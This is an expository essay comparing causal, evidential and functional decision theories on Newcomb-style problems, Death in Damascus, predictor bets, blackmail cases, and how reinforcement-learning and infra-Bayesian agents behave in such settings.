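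The hitchhiker's expected payoffs are each $1,000 lower than those with the boxes, because a hitchhiker left in the desert gets nothing instead of $1,000. If rescue is worth $1,000,000, someone who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and someone who wouldn't can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The driver doesn't have to be nearly this perceptive, since the paying rule is better whenever her accuracy is above about 50.03%. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* similarly argues that even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, the problem matters to anyone who would pay more than $1,000 to significantly improve their own chance of survival.

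### Two changes to causal decision theory

In the graph of the transparent problem, the chooser's act depends on the prediction as well as on her rule, because she sees the result of the prediction before she acts:

```
           Rule
          /    \
         v      v
       Act <-- Prediction
          \    /
           v  v
          Money
```

For an agent who sets her rule in this graph, the value of a rule has two parts:

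E[U | do(R = r)] = Σ P(Obs = x | do(R = r)) × E[U | do(R = r), Obs = x]

The sum runs over her possible observations. Usually her rule doesn't affect how probable each observation is. For example, a rule of carrying an umbrella under grey skies doesn't make grey skies more or less likely. The best rule then consists of the best act for each observation, and it makes no difference whether she chooses before or after looking. But with transparent boxes, adopting a one-boxing rule raises the probability of seeing a full box from 0.01 to 0.99. An agent who has seen the million and conditions on it assigns that observation a probability of 1 under every rule, so she no longer counts this increase, which is the main advantage of one-boxing.

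MacDermott and colleagues explain that a CDT agent needs two changes to act the way she would have wanted to commit to. She has to choose her decision rule instead of her act, and she has to stop conditioning on what she sees. The table shows what happens to a causal agent in front of a full box if she makes one change, both or neither, where q is the probability she gave to a full box before looking.

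| | She conditions on the full box | She doesn't condition on it |
|---|---|---|
| She sets her act | One box: $1,000,000. Both: $1,001,000 | One box: q × $1,000,000. Both: $1,000 more |
| She sets her rule | One box: $1,000,000. Both: $1,001,000 | One box: $990,010. Both: $11,000 |

Only an agent who makes both changes takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination updatelessness. If the predictor examined the rule the chooser now has, every arrow in the graph can stand for an ordinary physical cause, so an updateless version of CDT also takes one box, without needing FDT's logical arrows.

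In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, seeing a full box tells the agent which output of her function to set, but doesn't change her probabilities. Let t be the probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. She calculates:

EU(one-box if full) = $990,000 + t × $10

EU(two-box if full) = $10,010 + t × $990

One-boxing is better for every t. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the second box is probably empty, even though she can see that it is full.

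This looks less peculiar if the predictor works by simulating the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) remark in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an updateless agent acts as if she couldn't tell whether she is really making an observation or someone is only predicting how she would respond to it. Under Neal's assumptions about simulation, she really can't tell. Suppose the predictor simulates her in front of a full box, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser. If she is real, leaving the $1,000 costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, leaving it causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. One-boxing therefore gains at least $499,000 on average, and even a CDT agent does it if she cares about the real chooser's winnings. If she sees an empty box, she takes both, because the predictor simulates her only in front of a full box and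 so she knows she is real.

So a CDT agent can follow the best of the four rules while conditioning on everything she sees. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether this works in general. The ex ante optimal policy is the one the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point, and anthropics is reasoning about which observer one is.

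### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two features. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a physical graph or intervenes in a logical-causal graph. The second is whether she is updateless or "updateful", where an updateful agent chooses an act and conditions on what she has seen. Combining these features gives six theories. The plain names "EDT" and "CDT" refer to updateful theories, while "FDT" refers to an updateless one.

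| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the answer depends only on whether the agent is updateless, while with a twin it depends only on whether she recognises some link other than physical causation. Someone who one-boxes in Newcomb's original problem could be following any of these theories except ordinary CDT.

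As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, nobody had described updateful FDT before. An agent who follows it treats her act as logically affecting her rule, so she one-boxes when the second box is opaque. When she can see the million, she conditions on it and takes both boxes.

### Binding oneself in advance

A CDT agent agrees with the FDT agent about which rule is best before the predictor has studied her. Binding herself to that rule then would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. This would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so she would pay up to $979,010 to do so. In the desert, she would also pay for a contract that forced her to hand over the $1,000.

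Yudkowsky and Soares use binding to show that even a CDT agent must distinguish predictors from lesions if she can intervene early enough. Suppose that, before the predictor makes his forecast, someone offers to bind her to taking one box. She accepts, because this makes her much more likely to get the million. But if, before a lesion has caused any cancer, someone offers to bind her never to smoke, she refuses, because this would do nothing for her health.

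An EDT agent would also pay to bind herself, or even to be blindfolded. If the predictor foresaw the blindfold, she would face Newcomb's original problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent should expect accurate information to harm her. A CDT agent has no use for the blindfold, because she would take both boxes while wearing it.

They propose that an agent should simply act as she would have bound herself to act, without having to arrange the binding. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent can't lose in expectation by choosing among rules, since one of the rules is to do whatever looks best after each observation. This is correct if one judges the rules from before the observation. The philosophers David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham had both proposed choosing policies instead of acts.

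### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An AI system that can change its own code can bind itself to a policy. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a system that started with CDT would use this ability to correct only part of CDT's fault, so the choice of decision theory still matters. A CDT agent judges a change to its code by the effects the change causes, so at any given time it would rewrite itself to follow whichever policy has the best causal effects from that time on. It would then do well in Newcomb-like problems that began after the change but badly in those that began earlier.

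Suppose a predictor copies the agent's code on Monday. On Tuesday the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself, and on Wednesday the predictor runs Monday's copy through the same events to decide whether to fill the transparent box. Given the chance on Sunday, before the copy is made, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to take one box. On Tuesday it wouldn't, because changing its own code can no longer affect the copy, and a commitment to one-boxing could only lose it $1,000. But the copy reasons the same way on its simulated Tuesday, so the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the transparent box empty.

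Soares and Fallenstein's example, retro blackmail, has larger stakes. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy trading agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. He already has the agent's original code, but the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides. A CDT agent won't rewrite itself to refuse, because it reasons that the rewrite can't affect what the researcher learns from the old code, and that if the virus comes, paying is cheaper than not paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

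Updateless CDT fails here too, because in a physical graph the agent's present rule has no arrow to a prediction based on old code. On an FDT agent's graph, the old code and the present code compute the same answer, so setting the answer to "refuse" makes the researcher expect refusal and keep the virus to himself. Logical dependence therefore does matter when the predictor's information predates the rule the agent can set.

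### Why causalists still take the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they object to CDT because its followers would abandon it for future problems if they could. Some causalists, including the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT is inconsistent over time in this way but hold that the inconsistency is rational.

Causalists treat signing a binding contract in the desert and handing over $1,000 in the city as separate acts. They recommend signing because it causes the hitchhiker's rescue, but they can't recommend paying on that ground, because paying causes only the loss of $1,000. If the hitchhiker signed, she has no choice left to make in the city, and if she didn't, acting "as though" she had doesn't bring about anything that signing would have.

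Parfit himself drew a similar distinction in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), where he argues against Gauthier, who had linked the rationality of an act to the benefits of being disposed to perform it. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One makes himself into someone who always fulfils his threats, and regularly threatens to explode a bomb so as to enslave the other. It may well be in the other's interest to become someone who ignores threats, but according to Parfit, that wouldn't show that ignoring them is rational.

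Parfit's earlier book makes the general point about the theory that each person should do what is best for herself. Adams (1989) reports in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* that Parfit held that people are often worse off if they are disposed never to act against their own interests. Parfit therefore called the theory indirectly self-defeating, but denied that this makes it fail in its own terms. A causalist can say the same about CDT.

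Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument about binding gets its force from a simpler one, that FDT agents end up with more utility. This is the argument from riches again, and with transparent boxes it also counts against EDT. In *Riches and Rationality*, a character called Erica replies for the evidentialist that she knew her box was empty, while her richer rival Fred knew that his contained the million. They had different evidence and so faced different choices, and his greater wealth doesn't show that she chose badly.

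Erica's reply has some force, but it is close to that of the two-boxers, who also say that the one-boxers had more money in front of them. An FDT agent will answer both by saying that what Erica saw depended on how she would respond to a full box. Erica can accept this and still ask why it should matter to her now that the box is empty.

Which agents do better also depends on when one starts counting their winnings. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that taking both boxes leaves the chooser $1,000 better off whatever she sees. Elsewhere, he imagines a demon who reserves the million for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

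A causalist hitchhiker is left in the desert because she would keep the money once she reached the city. She can foresee this, but she can't prevent it unless someone offers her a binding contract. This is a serious objection to causal decision theory. But defenders of FDT also have to explain why an agent should give up $1,000 in the city when she has already been rescued.

### When a prediction depends on the act

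The predictor's rule for filling the box has to be worded carefully. Some versions of the transparent problem just say that he fills it if he expects the chooser to take one box. She sees the box before she chooses, however, so her act may depend on his forecast while his forecast depends on her act. For two of the four possible rules, this creates trouble:

| Her rule | Forecast "one box", so she sees a full box | Forecast "both", so she sees an empty box |
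|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Correct | Wrong |
| Always take both | Wrong | Correct |
| Take one box only if it is full | Correct | Correct |
| Take one box only if it is empty | Wrong | Wrong |

If she takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty, either forecast is self-fulfilling, and the problem doesn't specify which he makes. If she does the reverse, no forecast can be correct, so the problem's assumption that he is reliable can't hold for her.

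MacDermott and colleagues trace the trouble to a cycle in the graph:

```
     Badly stated                    Repaired

         Rule                          Rule
          |                           /    \
          v                          v      v
         Act ---> Prediction       Act <-- Prediction
          ^           |
          |           |
          +-----------+
```

A causal model of the kind used here can't contain a cycle, because we must be able to work out each variable from its causes without already knowing its effects. Replacing the causal claim with a statistical one doesn't help, because people who take one box only when it is empty would also falsify the claim that 99% of one-boxers find a full box and 99% of two-boxers find an empty one.

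Meacham avoids the problem by stipulating that agents can't follow such rules. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to let the prediction depend on the decision rule instead of the act. The predictor then forecasts how the chooser would respond to one observation, here a full box. The rule determines the forecast, and the rule and the forecast together determine the act, so the arrows no longer form a loop.

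With this wording, the predictor can also be right about the contrary chooser. He foresees that she would take both boxes if the second were full, so he leaves it empty. She sees the empty box, takes only that one and gets nothing. His prediction is still correct, because it was about what she would do if the box were full.

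## Death in Damascus: choices that undermine themselves

A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem doesn't need to know how likely the hidden box is to be full, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at any probability. In other problems with a predictor, the better act depends on what the predictor did, and the agent's best evidence about that is what she expects herself to do. Once she leans towards one act, another may look better.

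The standard example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, by Gibbard and Harper (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day Death knocks on his door there and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book of times and places, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in.

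In Levinstein and Soares's version, the traveller values her life at $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. Their Death is a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that he is right 99% of the time, both about people who stay and about people who flee. The graph is the same as for any predictor who studies how the agent decides:

```
        Decision rule
         /         \
        v           v
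    Her city    Death's city
         \         /
          v       v
          Survival
```

### How CDT's advice depends on what she expects to do

Let s be the traveller's probability that she will stay in Damascus. Her probability that Death is there is then 0.99s + 0.01(1 − s), or 0.01 + 0.98s. Setting her act doesn't move Death, so a CDT agent uses this figure for both options:

EU(stay) = $1,000 × (0.99 − 0.98s) = $990 − s × $980

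EU(flee) = $1,000 × (0.01 + 0.98s) − $1 = $9 + s × $980

| Her probability of staying | Probability that Death is in Damascus | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $10 | $989 | Flee |
| 0.9 | 89.2% | $108 | $891 | Flee |
| 0.5 | 50% | $500 | $499 | Stay |
| 0.1 | 10.8% | $892 | $107 | Stay |
| 0 | 1% | $990 | $9 | Stay |

According to CDT, she should flee if s is above 0.5005 and stay if it is below, so CDT recommends the city where she doesn't expect to be.

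An agent could apply CDT once, using her prior beliefs about herself. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes someone who normally has a 0.01% chance of travelling to Aleppo. On hearing Death's warning, she concludes that Damascus is 99.99% likely to be the fatal city and decides to leave. This method gives a definite answer, but once she is preparing to leave, she has excellent evidence that her calculation was wrong.

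An EDT agent does not have this problem. Her chance of surviving is 1% conditional on either staying or fleeing, and that chance is worth $10 to her. Fleeing also costs $1, so she stays.

### Ratifiable choices

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that she will make it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to make EDT agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. Paul Weirich and William Harper later adapted it to CDT. Neither choice is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, as the first and last rows of the table show. If the agent is going to stay, fleeing looks better by $979, and if she is going to flee, staying looks better by $981.

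A mixed choice, in which she lets chance pick the city, may be ratifiable when neither city is. Suppose the journey is free and Death can't predict her coin toss. If she tosses the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she has no reason to prefer one city to the other or to the toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as causal decision theory's answer to the original case, but it depends on her having a coin that Death can't predict.

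Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose a repair that doesn't need a coin. They measure how ratifiable an option is by assuming that she takes it, then subtracting the alternative's value from the option's value. Staying scores $10 − $989 = −$979 and fleeing scores $9 − $990 = −$981. Staying scores higher, so a causalist who follows the proposal also saves the fare. Jack Spencer objects that in some other cases the proposal forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than all the others, given the evidence that taking it provides.

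### Deliberating until the credences settle

Brian Skyrms studied deliberation as a process in which an agent calculates the value of her options, treats the result as evidence about what she will do, and calculates again. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius use this model to defend CDT. A traveller who is 90% confident that she will stay finds fleeing more attractive. Since she expects to do what looks best, she should become more confident that she will flee. But that makes Aleppo look more dangerous, so she has to recalculate.

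Suppose she moves her probability of staying up or down by 0.00025 for every dollar by which staying looks better or worse than fleeing. The probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.53, and approaches 0.5005, where both options have the same value and she has no reason to change it again. Other rules also lead to this equilibrium, as long as they raise the probability of whichever option looks better without making her certain of it at once.

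The equilibrium determines what she should believe about her choice, but not which city she should choose. Joyce thinks she may go to either. He doesn't count the regret she foresees against her choice, but Arntzenius does. Levinstein and Soares read Arntzenius as holding that CDT determines only what she should believe at the end of deliberation. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

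In an earlier version of their paper, Levinstein and Soares argue that she should decide by flipping a mental coin weighted to match her credences. Otherwise she could be badly calibrated, for example if she often ends up 50% confident of staying but stays 90% of the time. Death can predict how this coin will land, unlike the coin that made a mixed choice ratifiable.

At the equilibrium, the traveller values staying and fleeing at about $499.50 each. But an onlooker who knows Death's record would give her a 1% chance of survival and expect her to pay the fare about half the time, for an expected value of $9.50. The traveller, who also knows the record, can accept $9.50 as a forecast of her outcome and still use her own figures to compare her options, because the forecast doesn't hold Death's city fixed.

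### Levinstein and Soares's case for FDT

An FDT agent chooses her decision rule, and the city where Death waits depends on that rule. Staying is worth $10 and fleeing $9, so she stays. An EDT agent also stays in the basic case. Their only advantage over the deliberating causalist is that they save about 50 cents on average.

Levinstein and Soares therefore add cases in which more is at stake. In one, which they take from Ahmed, the journey is free, but the traveller can pay $1 for a truly random coin. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. Buying it raises her chance of survival from 1% to 50%. But on a causal calculation, the values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, since she survives in exactly one of the two cities, so at least one option is worth $500 or more. Buying the coin is worth the average of the two minus the $1 price, or $499, so she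 doesn't buy it.

They concede that some version of CDT might recommend the coin. Their more general counterexample adds the option of paying $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies there gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to the traveller. The table gives her net gain in dollars, with survival again worth $1,000:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
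| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, both cities are better than the mountain, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing. But if Death's predictions are 99% accurate, climbers average about $495 and people who go to either city average $10. EDT and FDT agents both climb. Levinstein and Soares say that only the FDT agent does so for the right reason, because an EDT agent would give just as much weight to a correlation that didn't depend on her decision.

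A causalist who takes both boxes has already accepted this kind of result. Olympus, like one-boxing, is a dominated option with a large reward for people whom a predictor expected to choose it. The causalist can say of the climbers what Schwarz says of the one-boxers, that doing better on average doesn't show that they chose rationally. Levinstein and Soares expect more readers to find the causalist's advice absurd in this case. They may be right, but a reader who finds dominance compelling in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to give it up here.

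Their reason is that Death's city depends on the traveller's decision procedure. They say this holds whatever method Death uses, provided he is reliable. But they accept that an FDT agent takes both boxes against a purely statistical predictor, such as one she knows relies on eye colour. If Death similarly relied on people's home towns, her choice of decision rule wouldn't affect where he went, but her expectations about her own choice would still be evidence of where he was. She would then face the same unstable calculation as a CDT agent, because FDT removes the instability only when the agent recognises that Death's city depends on her decision procedure.

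An updateless agent also needs to know how Death decides whom to warn. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the Alignment Forum, points out that Death can't warn everyone who is about to die and always be right. Someone who would die if she stayed in Damascus might respond to a warning by fleeing to Aleppo, where she would survive. How she responds to warnings therefore affects whether Death can truthfully warn her, and the usual story leaves this out.

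### The murder lesion

Levinstein and Soares also discuss a case that Joyce had analysed, in which the roles are partly reversed. A citizen is aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all who shoot miss. Of people without it, 10% shoot, and all who shoot hit.

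With the lesion's probability at 0.2, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so a CDT agent who stops deliberating there shoots. But two thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth about −16.7. If she keeps deliberating, she settles at 25% confidence that she has the lesion, where the two options are equally good. If the correlation between shooting and having the lesion were nearly perfect, she would shoot about a quarter of the time and average −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0.

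FDT's verdict depends on how the lesion works. FDT's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so a lesion can't change it. Levinstein and Soares suggest that the lesion sometimes makes people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever FDT recommends. The recommendation then affects only people whose choice the lesion hasn't overridden. One in five of them has the lesion, so FDT uses the original figure of 0.2 and recommends shooting.

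They acknowledge that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. This is reasonable, but causalists give the same answer when their opponents point to the rich one-boxers or the happy climbers. Both sides discount some differences in average winnings, but they disagree about which differences the agent's decision controls.

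### A bet that a causalist buys

In the cases so far, a causalist can complain that the predictor rewards people for irrationality. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which people who disregard CDT get no reward. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no way of randomising that she can't predict.

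Whichever box he buys, it contains the $3 with probability 0.25. The seller's expected profit, and the buyer's expected loss, is:

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

An EDT or FDT agent keeps his dollar. A CDT agent asks how likely each box is to be full, whatever he does. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These two figures add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. By his calculation, buying that box is worth at least:

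0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He therefore buys it. After paying, he realises that it is probably empty and worth only $0.75, which he could have foreseen.

The seller can make the loss certain by adding one more offer. She makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent who can't commit himself in advance knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, to lose $0.25 on average from that purchase, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and Dutch book arguments are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility.

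### Replies to the bet

The causalist can point out that declining isn't ratifiable either. If the buyer is going to decline, the seller has probably foreseen it and filled both boxes, so by causal reasoning buying one would be worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. From this point of view, the evidentialist passes up a profitable purchase. But if a buyer acts on this reasoning, the seller has probably foreseen that too and put the money only in the box he doesn't choose, and the buyer knows this before he pays.

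The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, he still expects to gain at least 5 cents and she still makes 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The seller could also fully predict a deterministic computer program whose source code she can read, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

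Tossing an unpredictable coin would turn the loss into a profit, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss one. He is at best indifferent, and he remains exploitable if he breaks ties alphabetically. The seller can also empty the boxes if she sees him use a coin. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the CDT agent decides without it and the original bet exploits him again.

Requiring the buyer's choice to be ratifiable helps only if he can randomise unpredictably. If he can't, buying the first box, buying the second and declining are all unratifiable, so the requirement rules out every option. Tossing a coin is also unratifiable if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise.

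Another defence concerns the Monday offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that a sequence of choices should be evaluated by evaluating each choice in it, since an agent controls only the choice in front of her. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that some disagreements between an agent's earlier and later selves are harmless. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causalist stops wanting to bind himself once the predictor has observed him, because he can no longer influence what is in the box. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The defence also doesn't apply to the single offer of two boxes, which involves no sequence of choices.

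On Tuesday, a causalist could also follow the policy he would have chosen on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but he would still lose money if he were offered only the boxes. If the policy is instead the one he would have chosen before the first decision in the story, an unrelated decision can oddly change what he does. Suppose he decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, the predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. He takes one box because on Thursday he would have wanted to commit to it, but he would have taken both if he had never faced the peppermint decision.

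The most promising repair in the paper keeps two-boxing. The buyer considers several probability distributions instead of one, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both boxes look like bad purchases, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, since doing so is better by $1,000 on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their bet a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is hard to see a good answer for a version of CDT with a single probability distribution and no unpredictable coin, but a causalist who uses several distributions can decline the bet and still follow dominance.

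### What a learning system converges to

An AI system may face problems like these without following any decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a system tries acts and comes to favour those that led to high rewards. A value-based learner does this by estimating the reward that follows each act in each situation and increasingly choosing the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study what such a learner ends up doing when its rewards depend both on the act it takes and on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

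Self-driving cars are one example. A car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days will look safer on those days, since other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. But once a cautious model is common, people learn that it always gives way and cut in front of it. The experiment measures the effect of a cautious act but not how other drivers respond to a cautious policy.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing adds 5 to either outcome. A learner that takes one box 80% of the time averages 8 when it takes one box and 13 when it takes both. It therefore shifts towards two-boxing, which pays more than one-boxing at every p. If it ends up always taking both boxes, it gets 5 each time, whereas always taking one would have earned 10.

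The learner averages the rewards that followed each act, which is an evidential calculation. If the predictor forecast each act with a fixed accuracy of 99%, the learner would see large rewards after one-boxing and small ones after two-boxing, and would learn to take one box. But this predictor knows only the policy, so the act that the learner happens to draw from it gives no further information about the prediction, and the evidential calculation favours two-boxing, much as in the tickle defence.

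Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. If a learner settled on a policy under which another act would yield more reward, but kept trying every act, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would change its policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges and that it ends up choosing the acts it rates highest. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would yield.

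A ratifiable policy needn't be a good one. In one example, a learner plays a coordination game against an opponent that uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose the first act, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing the second act is ratifiable, so a learner can end up with 1 when it could get 2.

A learner may also never converge. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the next situation vary continuously with the policy, but some learners can't reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, where Death knows the policy but not the outcome of each random draw, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner never mixes evenly, because it chooses the act it currently rates highest except when it occasionally explores at random.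 It favours one city until experience shows that the other is safer, then switches, and its policy never settles. A learner that mixes more smoothly can reach an even split in some problems, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem in which it drifts away whenever it gets close to the only ratifiable policy.

The share of visits the learner makes to each city over all of training may converge even though its policy keeps changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a related difficulty for agents that learn at the same time. Each agent's best policy shifts as the others learn, and its stored experience comes from policies the others no longer follow. When only the average of the policies converges, the last saved version of an agent can be a poor guide to what training achieved.

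### An agent that knows the rules in advance

A system can avoid the learner's mistake by comparing whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) tests an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents whose models can't capture the world exactly. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it chooses the policy with the best worst case, similar to Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggested repair.

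In their Newcomb problem, the hidden prize is $10 and the visible one $1. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability p of taking one box, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected winnings are:

$10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + $1 × (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 adds $10 × (2α − 1) and costs $1, so taking one box is better when the accuracy α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

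They gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that in this setting there is "nothing to be learned". The agent's model already included the policy's influence on the prediction, so the agent didn't have to discover it. Any planner that maximised the formula above would make the same choice. The result therefore can't be compared directly with those of Bell and colleagues, whose learners had to learn each act's reward from experience.

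Aryal and colleagues' agent does learn in another experiment, but that experiment has no predictor. The agent chooses between two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that usually gives the higher reward occasionally loses 1,000 points. In one test, 99% of worlds were risky, but an ordinary Bayesian agent had assumed that only 1% were. It suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its score. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

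## Blackmail and the bomb: cases against functional decision theory

Death in Damascus is awkward for CDT because the agent keeps finding reasons against whatever she is about to do. FDT avoids this problem, but its critics have described cases in which it recommends an option that the agent can see is worse than another.

### One dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections. In his main example, a woman has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers.

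Schwarz thinks the blackmail victim should obviously pay, and CDT and EDT both recommend paying. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers usually don't target people who would refuse.

Schwarz doesn't put a figure on ruin. Suppose it costs $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay. With probability e, she also mistakenly approaches someone who would refuse. An FDT agent who has already received the demand still compares the two rules as they looked before it arrived:

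EU(pay if blackmailed) = −$1

EU(refuse if blackmailed) = −e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better only if e is below one in a million. If the blackmailer wrongly approached one refuser in a thousand, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, and an FDT agent would pay the dollar. The example therefore requires a blackmailer so accurate that she almost never approaches a refuser.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who makes a larger demand. She has a computer program that will publish material costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, and once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She runs it only if she expects the victim to pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing costs the victim $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the blackmail letter and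 knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It pays if the error rate is above 0.1%.

The advantage of refusing comes entirely from cases in which no demand arrives. Schwarz argues that this is a problem for the claim that Joyce's theorem about expected utility can be adapted to FDT. The theorem assumes that an agent who supposes she does something is certain, under that supposition, that she does it. But if she supposes that FDT recommends refusing, she should conclude that she probably never gets the chance to refuse.

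### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note in which she wrote that she had predicted "right" and so had planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

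CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. For an FDT agent, let V be the money she would give up to avoid burning to death:

EU(take the left box on seeing the bomb) = −V / 10²⁴

EU(take the right box on seeing the bomb) ≈ −$100

She takes the left box unless V is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. In the table, "giving in" means paying the blackmailer or paying for the right box, and V is $10 million.

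| Case | Cost of giving in | Cost of holding out when the threat is real | FDT agent holds out if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's blackmail | $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The blackmailer's program | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The bomb | $100 | $10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

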